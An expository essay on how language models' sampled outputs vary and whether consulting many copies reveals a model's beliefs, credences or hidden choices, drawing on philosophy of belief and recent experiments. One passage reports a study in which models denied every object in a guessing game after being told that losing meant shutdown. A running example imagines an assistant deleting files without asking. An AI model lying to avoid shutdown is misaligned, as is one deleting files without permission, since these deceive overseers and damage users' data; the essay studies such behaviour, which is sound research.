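# When an AI system must consult copies of itself to learn what it believes

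## How a model answers, and what its copies are

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the assistants people use for writing, coding and office work run on such models. Developers and users often ask an assistant what it believes or how it would act in some situation. Some developers want good answers for safety reasons. Anthropic asks Claude to try "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so" in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. But a model can give many different answers to the same question, and a single answer doesn't show what the others would be. Some systems therefore run the model many times and base their report about it on the results.

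Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a user's folder. The user asks whether it seeks permission before deleting files, then tells it to clear out the folder. A tester sends this request ten times, each time in a fresh conversation with an identical folder. In seven runs, the assistant answers that it always asks first, then lists the files it would remove and waits. In the other three, it answers that it removes plainly outdated files without asking, and it removes them. Each answer was true of its own conversation, but none accurately described how the assistant behaves in general, which would have been something like "I ask first about seven times in ten".

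### From a context to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its context is all the text it can use at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any files it has opened, and its own answer so far. From the context the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Separate software, the decoder, then picks one token. It usually picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen a fifth of the time. Keeling and Street (2024) call this a weighted lottery in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The system adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. In Keeling and Street's example,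 a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*. The first pick is "David", and the next, with "David" now in the context, is "Fincher".

Because each token joins the context, an early draw can determine much of what follows. If the assistant's answer about the folder opens with "Yes", the model computes every later token from a context that contains that "Yes", so the rest of the sentence and the action after it will tend to fit. In *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal trace such a split in a customer-service agent. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, and its actions are short pieces of generated text that other software reads as commands. In their example, a few different tokens turn a command to look up an order into a command to pass the case to a human. Bjarnason and colleagues found in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026)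 that repeated runs of coding agents diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

The decoder has a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T, raises the number e to the result, and divides by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy vocabulary of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

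| Action | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a question | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores and their ranking are the same in every column. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the model's probabilities, but not the knowledge stored in the model. As T approaches zero, the top-ranked token takes all the probability, and the decoder picks the most likely token at each step, a method called greedy decoding.

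The same arithmetic applies to the folder. Assume, for simplicity, that the choice between asking and deleting hangs on a single token, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 0.84 to 0.16, and at temperature 2 it becomes 0.60 to 0.40. Near zero the assistant asks every time. A tester who had chosen greedy decoding would have seen ten careful assistants and no trace of the other behaviour, although the weights, the numbers that training fixed inside the model, were the same throughout. (A real answer involves hundreds of draws, and temperature acts on each of them, so the actual figures would differ.)

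Even temperature zero does not guarantee one answer. A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch. Hydari and Iqbal, citing work at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups and rounds its sums. This changes the tokens' scores only slightly, but when two tokens are almost tied, it is enough to change which token the model picks. Tools and live data also add variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two runs of one coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail.

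How much runs differ depends on the model and the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each, and earned full credit on 42 in all five runs and on six in none. Both studies measured success at tasks, and a model's statements about itself may vary more or less than its task results. A split as wide as 70 to 30 is therefore possible, but nobody should assume one without checking.

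### Policy, run, copy and ensemble

Four terms distinguish the parts of the folder case. The policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context, and the model's weights and sampling settings determine it. The 70/30 split is a property of the policy. The definition includes the sampling settings because the same weights can produce a different split, as the temperature figures show.

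Nobody can look up the split directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of just twenty tokens. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can easily compute the probability of one particular sentence, but the probability that the assistant asks permission is the sum of the probabilities of all possible outputs that would count as asking, in whatever words. A practical way to estimate that sum is to draw outputs and count how many ask permission.

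A run is one use of the policy, from a given context to a finished output. Only runs act in the world. The policy may give asking for permission a probability of 0.7, but the run working in a given folder either asks or deletes.

A copy is another run of the same weights, and it shares no memory with the first run unless someone passes text between them. Copies can run on the same machine or on different ones, so ten requests to one server produce ten copies of each other. Hydari and Iqbal consider two replicas on separate machines, whose decoders draw tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. If the replicas have the same weights, context, settings and generator state, and the numerical conditions are controlled, they will produce the same text token for token. The computation inside the model involves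 no randomness, so copies given the same request differ because their draws differ, or because something in the serving conditions or the surroundings does.

An ensemble is a set of runs together with the rule or reader that combines them into one result. The tester's ten runs and the rule "take the more common answer" form an ensemble whose result is that the assistant asks. The same ten runs and the rule "give the proportions" form a different ensemble, whose result is 70 to 30. Either result may fail to match the policy. If the true probability of asking is 0.7, a batch of ten runs has only about a 27 percent chance of containing exactly seven that ask, and six or eight would not be unusual.

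The difference between a policy and a run matters in practice for a company with many users. Anthropic's document says that because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and it suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. In the folder example, about 300 of those users would lose files without having been asked.

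### What copies share and what they do not

Copies share the same weights, so they share any mistakes the model learned in training. Suppose training left the model with the idea that a folder named "temp" never holds anything of value. The ten runs may still differ on whether to ask permission, but all ten will describe the contents of such a folder as safe to remove. Asking more copies cannot expose an error that every copy makes. Separate models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. One of several reasons Anthropic gives for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment is that its errors can "be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's.

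Copies of a model do not share a memory. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, points out that instances of a model have separate contexts, and that many exist only briefly, to carry out one subtask with no information about how it fits into the larger job. Nothing from the tester's third conversation, in which the assistant deleted the files, carries over to the fourth. So a model cannot recall how it has usually behaved, as a person might think back over the last few times they cleared out a cupboard. A developer who wants a run to take account of what other runs did has to put a record of them into its context.

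Copies often differ in context too. The tester sent each copy the same request and the same folder, which seldom happens outside a test. One copy may be asked about permission in an idle chat with no files, while another is two hours into a cleaning job with instructions to work quickly. The prompt and setting in which someone samples a model for a report are called the elicitation context, which can differ from the setting in which the model acts. The policy gives probabilities for a given context, so if the split is 70 to 30 in the chat, the split in the cleaning job may be different.

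### Draw, read, report

A self-sampling report is a statement about a model that a person or system makes by drawing several of the model's outputs and reading them. The tester's finding about the folder is one example. Another is the reply of an assistant that receives the question about permission, starts ten copies of itself and bases its reply on their answers. Hydari and Iqbal stress that such procedures are added around the model. A single pass through a standard model does not branch into alternatives and compare them, so a developer who wants a comparison has to build it.

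A system produces every such report in the same three steps. It first draws samples by running the model several times, from one context or from several variants. The number of runs, the temperature and the prompt limit what it can find. With one run it would never discover a split, and with three runs it would see only requests for permission about a third of the time.

The next step, reading, turns the outputs into a result. The simplest method is a vote, in which a program counts the answers and keeps the most common one, as in the technique called self-consistency. In a summary, a model reads the outputs and describes their range in words. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) produce some of the descriptions they study in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* this way. In a debate, copies see one another's answers and argue before a final answer is reached. In a critique, a copy looks for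 faults in an output, often so that the model can revise it. A vote leaves the outputs unchanged, whereas debate and critique feed text from one run into another, generating new outputs in contexts the original runs never had.

In the last step, the system decides how much of the result to report. A majority report gives only the most common answer, such as "I ask before deleting files." A frequency report gives every answer and how often it occurred, such as "In seven runs of ten I asked, and in three I deleted the files without asking." Both reports can be based on the same ten runs. A user with irreplaceable photographs in the folder would want the frequency report, because it shows that the system sometimes deletes files without asking.

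A recurring question about such reports is whether the model needs the samples. Every run has the same weights, and the weights and sampling settings together fix the 70/30 split. It seems possible that one run could state the split without drawing any samples. But a loaded die also fixes its odds, and people usually learn them by throwing it. Experiments can test whether a model is in a better position than someone who throws the die and keeps count.

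The report "seven times in ten" is a claim about the policy in the context where the tester sampled it. A user may take it as a statement of what the assistant believes about deleting files, or as a forecast of what a single run will do in the user's own folder a minute later. And if the assistant consults ten copies before it answers questions but none before it deletes files, the system that gives the report is not quite the same as the system that deletes the files.

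## What it would be for a model to believe something

Suppose the owner of a folder named "temp" asks whether the assistant believes the files in it are safe to delete. The question could be about the answer the assistant gives at that moment, such as "Yes, you can remove those." It could be about a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represents the claim and helps cause what the assistant writes and does. Or it could be about a standing tendency to call the files safe however the owner words the question, and to delete them during a cleaning job without suggesting a backup.

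A person's momentary answer can also differ from their standing tendency. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel calls what the person affirms an occurrent judgment, distinct from the person's dispositional belief.

The choice between these meanings affects what copies can contribute. If a belief is the answer a run gives, a copy that answers differently has a different belief. If it is an internal pattern, a researcher could look for the pattern directly. Copies matter most if a belief is a standing tendency, because each run gives only a little evidence of it.

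### Three accounts of belief

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that believing something is nothing more than being disposed to do and experience certain things. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, as salt tends to dissolve when put in water. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprise if they find none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions the belief's dispositional stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, but the more of the cluster a person has, and the more central those parts are, the more accurate it is to say that they hold the belief.

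Failing to show a belief doesn't always count against having it. Joe may know he has beer but be too stingy to offer a guest any. Schwitzgebel treats this as an excused deviation, and he thinks no explicit rule can separate excused deviations from the rest.

Other people fit a stereotype only in part. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel writes that once we have described all her dispositions, "there are no further facts to report." He also denies that she has a middling credence of, say, 0.6, as someone might about an election, because in some situations she is confident that her son smokes and in others that he doesn't.

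Geraldine's case shows how tallying answers can mislead. Seven of ten runs might produce an unqualified answer that the temp files are safe, and the other three an unqualified answer that they are not. Or all ten might produce "probably safe, I'd put it at 70 percent". A vote would score the first set 7 to 3 and the second 10 to 0, but only the second looks like a credence of 0.7.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system believes a proposition if that belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. To interpret a system, an observer treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett excludes a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. He considers the success of an interpretation an objective matter.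 But when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory views, the method may yield no clear answer, and then he thinks there is no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. For the assistant, his test would be whether crediting it with the belief about temp folders helps an observer predict what it will do in new ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, representationalists hold that a person believes P if and only if they stand in the believing relation to a mental representation that means P. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, use this view to explain cases like Geraldine's. They argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another, and draw on different fragments in different situations. Geraldine would then hold both beliefs, and her behaviour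 would depend on which one she accessed. By the same reasoning, a split of 7 to 3 could mean that training left two conflicting representations in the assistant's weights, and the tally would measure how often runs used each.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind works inside. Researchers can at least look inside a language model to see how it works.

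Not every account of belief would count a model as a believer. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes for belief include conscious experiences such as surprise, and whether models have any is an open question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs on all viable interpretationist theories and on all viable "narrow" dispositionalist theories, which don't require such experiences. The case for consulting copies requires only a narrow theory.

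### The argument for consulting copies

The argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is a disposition to answer and act in certain ways.
2. One output is one manifestation of that disposition.
3. Measuring a disposition takes many manifestations.
4. So a model, like anyone else, can find out what it believes only by collecting many of its outputs.

Representationalists think a belief is a cause of a model's outputs rather than a disposition, so a researcher who can examine the belief itself has no need to count outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give practical reasons for looking inside. Economists find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models showed too little behaviour to go on, though this is less true now that agents carry out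 long tasks with software tools. Researchers can, however, read every activation, which is any number the model computes while it processes a text.

Their main example of such a method is the probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's activations and estimates whether the model treats a sentence as true. Researchers usually train it on sentences whose truth they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling what a probe finds a belief:

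- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on matters where the model ought to know the truth.
- Coherence: they should fit together logically, and rewording a sentence should not change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

A probe can meet one standard and fail another. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored over 80 percent on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing whether the model's answers get worse, as Marks and Tegmark did with true-or-false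 questions.

Later probes do better. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used them to measure how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the belief about Oslo more fragile. For each believed claim P, they took every other claim x that the model did not disbelieve, and probed the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is

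γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x),

where t is the lowest probability of truth among the claims that the probe classed as beliefs. They tested 12 models in three subject areas. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them in conversation, in 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject. The probe reads a sentence without drawing any tokens, so this is a measure of a standing belief that needs no copies and predicts behaviour to some degree.

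What a probe learns still depends on how researchers use the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that activations early in a model's computation seem to capture surface features of sentences, and that asking the model to assess correctness changes the pattern a probe learns. Researchers also need something to check probes against, and that can require samples too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it. It checks probes against the model's "default belief", a stance that the ordinary helpful assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers verified each default belief with five samples at temperature 1. A stance that the assistant took only 80 percent of the time would pass that check about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

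Even if beliefs are dispositions, an output may not manifest the belief in question. It can also reflect a habit of reassuring users, or a character set up by the prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) investigates whether a model's statements in a persona differ from what it internally treats as true. If a user has told the assistant to play a careless office worker, and it calls the temp files safe, the answer may be as weak a guide to its belief as Joe's failure to offer a beer. Asking ten copies the same question tests one disposition ten times. The belief about temp folders would also show in what the assistant deletes and what it warns about, so a tester who followed Schwitzgebel would give the copies varied questions and tasks.

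We can sometimes identify a disposition without collecting many of its manifestations. A chemist can work out from a salt's composition that it will dissolve, and people can usually say whether they think there is beer in the fridge without watching themselves walk to it. Experiments on introspection test whether models can do anything similar. A single answer might also be enough if it reliably reflected the model's credence.

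### From answers to credences

Keeling and Street examine how researchers infer a model's credences from its outputs. They understand a credence as a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. They think language models plausibly have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive, and ask whether the usual methods would detect them.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and to take an answer of "75%" as a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the decoder picks the figure by weighted random sampling. Another run might have produced "90%", so even if the model has a credence, whether a given report matches it depends on chance. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), citing work by Freedman and Toni, adds that the credences models report break basic axioms of probability. The axioms require, for instance,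 that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

Random error alone doesn't make a report useless. A bathroom scale that wavers by a kilo still gives a rough weight, and people can step on it several times. Researchers can likewise run the model a hundred times, ask for its confidence each time, and see where the figures cluster. Or they can ask the question itself each time and count the answers. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, they infer a credence of about 0.95. If it names Fincher in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer about 0.4 for Fincher.

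The trouble with both kinds of count is that they depend on temperature, which enters the formula for a token's probability, called softmax:

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T),

where x_k is the score of token k. The count for Fincher therefore shifts just as the split over the folder did. If one token decides between him and a single rival, 95 percent at T = 1 becomes 81 percent at T = 2 and 99.7 percent at T = 0.5. If the model has a credence, it presumably lies in the weights, which are the same in all three cases. The person running the test has changed the count by changing a setting.

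Many decoders also discard the less likely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. When p is near zero, almost every run gives the same answer, which a tester could mistake for near-certainty on the model's part.

In defense of the method, Keeling and Street reply that some settings are less arbitrary than others. They suggest that testers set both temperature and p to 1. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, so that setting yields the probabilities that training adjusted, and setting p to 1 keeps the whole distribution. This reasoning best fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly, so an assistant's probabilities at temperature 1 partly reflect what raters liked.

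Keeling and Street point out that, even with these settings, nobody has explained why a model's credence should show up in the proportions of its answers. Answers clearly vary for other reasons in some cases. A model asked to name any one of Fincher's films may say *Seven* in some runs and *Zodiac* in others without being unsure who directed either. A model asked to pick a number may also vary its answers without being unsure of anything. Proportions might also match how often a model is right, a property called calibration, without being credences. Lin and colleagues have pointed out that a model could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person.

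The gap is more serious on some accounts of belief than on others. If a credence is an inner cause, someone has to show that it causes the proportions. Dispositionalists have less to explain, because they count the tendency to answer "Fincher" as part of the belief. But it is only one part, so they would also want to know whether the model's other answers and actions are consistent with it.

### Three bridges that fail

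Researchers who can see the token probabilities might skip the counting and read the credence from them. Keeling and Street point out that the probabilities belong to tokens, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition, so researchers need a "bridge principle" to get from one to the other. Suppose that a model receives the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and gives these probabilities to its first token:

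| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure, Absolutely | 0.12 |
| No | 0.18 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Triangle, Basingstoke and other irrelevant tokens | 0.08 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", here 0.50. This leaves out "Sure" and "Absolutely", which mean the same thing. The additive principle includes their probabilities, for a total of 0.62. But the probabilities of the affirmative and negative answers add up to only 0.80, because the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are neither.

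The normalised principle divides the probability of an affirmation by the combined probability of an affirmation or a denial, which gives 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775. It leaves out "Triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the claim. That reason doesn't apply to "Probably", which does express one. Counting "Probably" as a full yes gives 0.74 / 0.92, or 0.804. Counting it as seven-tenths of a yes gives 0.765. Nothing in the model's output settles which is right, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the confidence the word expresses.

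In this example the choice shifts the result by only a few points, which could be acceptable for many practical purposes. Keeling and Street object instead to the claim that any of these figures is the model's credence.

### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take an approach closer to Dennett's. They ask whether a single number that an observer infers from some of a model's answers can predict the others.

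The study tested nine models on three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts at temperature 1 for each of 500 cases of each kind. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

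Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind all 16 answers lay one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. For each decision they fitted the equation

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The number α describes how readily the model takes that particular action, and β how sharply its choice depends on the belief. Each prompt has its own α and β, but the same z has to serve for every prompt about a given patient. If a model's answers were incoherent, no value of z would predict them well.

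Smolin and Wilder hid some of each model's answers and predicted them from the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the single numerical probability the model reported predicted the hidden answers over 90 percent as well, measured above chance, as a belief inferred from all the other answers. That is evidence against the premise that measuring a belief always takes many manifestations, and it makes reported confidence look better than Keeling and Street's objection suggests. However, Smolin and Wilder needed the other answers to establish that the single report was a good measure. The problems were also about patients, players and experiments, and a model's reports about its own behaviour could be worse.

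The result doesn't supply the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

They also looked at whether the belief belongs to the weights or to a particular run. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then drew five probability reports from each piece. About half of the variation in the reports on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Copies of a model therefore begin with much in common, but a run that has reasoned for a while may hold a belief that fresh copies don't share.

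### The paraphrase problem

Keeling and Street raise one more objection, which applies to counts as well as to token probabilities. A model can give different probabilities to "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" The questions mean the same thing, so there is no good reason to rely on one rather than the other.

Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios that called for a judgment about the ordinary meaning of words, and varied the wording of the question but not its content. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave one judgment under some wordings and the opposite under others. These were borderline matters of interpretation, where instability is least surprising. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026)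 likewise found answers to subjective questions less stable than answers to objective ones. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes work by Rupprecht and colleagues with questions from the World Values Survey, in which larger models were generally more robust but all of them remained sensitive to paraphrase.

Totals over many questions can hide such changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-3.5's answers to 419 questions fell into three classes in shares of 52.3, 25.5 and 22.2 percent before paraphrasing and 51.0, 26.1 and 22.9 percent after. Shares can stay this steady even if many individual answers change, as long as the changes roughly cancel out, so the study also measures how often individual answers flip.

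Suppose the assistant calls the temp files safe in nine runs of ten when the user asks "Are these files safe to delete?", but in only five of ten when the user asks "Is it true that these files are safe to delete?" Running a thousand copies on each question would only make the two figures more precise. Pooling the two sets of answers equally gives 70 percent. But if the tester had used three wordings that behave like the first and one like the second, the pooled figure would be 80 percent, so the result depends on which wordings the tester thought of. Keeling and Street consider pooling answers across wordings a plausible solution, but want an independent reason to think it would reveal the assistant's credence.

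Smolin and Wilder's equation partly solves this problem by letting each prompt have its own bias. They tested this with prompts that present the same choice in different ways. One told the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, which is worth taking at the same probabilities. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take the bet. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined this way, such differences largely disappeared. A tester who knows about a steady bias can correct for it, but Smolin and Wilder learned the biases from hundreds of patients and games. Someone with a single question about temp folders has no such data, and can't tell whether the nine in ten or the five in ten is the distorted figure.

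If no correction makes the figures agree, the accounts of belief differ on what the assistant believes. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard implies that a method whose reading changes with the wording has not found a belief about the files. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the two questions draw on different stored beliefs, and would look for evidence of both inside the model. Dennett would allow that there may be no fact about which of the two the assistant believes. Schwitzgebel would describe the assistant as he describes Geraldine, by listing what it tends to say and do under each wording, and would not expect one number to replace the list.

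## When a model says it has something in mind and no choice has been made

Every copy of a model can have a view on the files in a temp folder or the director of a film, but a model can also make a claim about a single conversation, such as that it has just thought of an object and is keeping it secret. Copies are a good check on such a claim because a tester can start several from the same point in the conversation and see whether they name the same object.

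### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a chatbot that plays the first role. Suppose the chatbot confirms that its object is a stringed instrument, and the user then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names a violin. If the user regenerates the reply, it may name a guitar, which fits its earlier answers just as well.

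Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the ones before, without having settled on an object. They describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", meaning a probability distribution over the ways the conversation could continue. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the reveal the chatbot picks one of those left. They think the character a chatbot plays works the same way, with the model narrowing a range of characters as the dialogue goes on rather than committing to one in advance.

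Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* why regenerating the reply is a fair test. Copies with the same transcript are in the same internal state until the decoder draws the next token, so none of them can hold a hidden choice that the others lack. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed.

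Shkolnikov's experiments with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, published in September 2026, make it unlikely that the copies share one choice that the decoder sometimes fails to report. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, the answers spread across all ten. In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models then assigned about 99.9 percent of their answer probability to 8. Because the models almost always report a choice that is in the context, random sampling when they answer can't explain the spread.

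Shkolnikov also let the decoder pick an option and wrote the result into the conversation. The models' later answers followed that pick in about 99 percent of branches. The models also gave reasons for the option, even though a random draw had selected it.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly select one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After each question, they opened a separate branch of the conversation and asked the model which number it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed on every turn. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief about its target. But in Shkolnikov's tests, answers drifted this way only when the context contained no choice, and they almost stopped drifting when the prompt supplied one. The simpler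 explanation is that the models had no belief about a target, and their answers changed because each question changed the context.

### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that never requires the model to reveal its secret. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the conversation continues with a reply saying it has. The researchers then ask each copy a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and run 200 trials for each number from 1 to 10.

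Suppose that every copy really has fixed a number before the question arrives, and that it answers honestly. Let q₁ be the probability that the number is 1, q₂ the probability that it is 2, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, because each copy has exactly one number. They also can't depend on the question, which comes later. A copy asked about 7 says yes only if its number is 7, so the share of yes answers to that question should be about q₇. The same goes for the other nine, and therefore

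P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀ = 1.

This holds no matter how lopsided the choice is. If every copy always picked 7, the rate for 7 would be 1 and the rates for the other numbers would be 0. With 200 trials per question, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 0.13.

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest of them from April 2025. These are some of the totals:

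| Model | Released | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.030 |

Seven of the 17 models scored exactly 0. Their copies all claimed to have a number between 1 and 10 in mind, but together they denied every number in that range. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a model judges how likely each guess is to be right. Each has a one-in-ten chance, so "no" is always more likely to be correct.

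A total far from 1 is evidence that the model hasn't fixed on a number, but a total near 1 is only weak evidence that it has, because a model that said yes at random to each of ten numbers a tenth of the time would also score 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got a good score for ten numbers only by coincidence. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, its total should have stayed at 1, but it was 2.18 for three numbers, 1.6 for five, 2.025 for nine and 0.08 for twenty. With three numbers, its copies said yes to each about 73 percent of the time on average.

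A model could also produce a total of 0 by having a number and lying about it. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, made models write down their chosen object on every turn of a guessing game, then split the conversation into branches that each asked about a different object. Under ordinary rules, none of the three models denied all the objects. When the prompt said that admitting the object meant losing and that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42 percent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27 percent. GPT-4o never did. So a row of noes doesn't by itself prove that no choice existed. In the number game, though, nobody gave the model a reason to lie, and its context contained no number. If copies in identical states were hiding a number, it would have to be the same one, and a tester could check for that by asking some of them to reveal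 it.

### The yes-no game

Huang and colleagues also looked for contradictions within a single conversation. They asked a model to think of an object, then asked it up to 250 questions comparing the object with others in size, length, weight, density or hardness. A model fails when no object on the researchers' list of 60 fits all its answers, for instance because it has described its object as heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without failing in 13.5 percent of its games.

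This is weaker evidence than the number game. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct rankings and told it the object at every step, it still failed in 72.5 percent of games, so most of its contradictions may have had causes other than not having an object in mind. Passing wouldn't show much either, since a model that checks each answer against the previous ones can stay consistent without having an object in mind.

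### Hangman and the private scratchpad

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the problem was easy to fix. A chatbot could record its object in a monologue hidden from the user, or include it in the visible conversation in encoded form. Either way, the chatbot has made a choice that it can consult in later turns.

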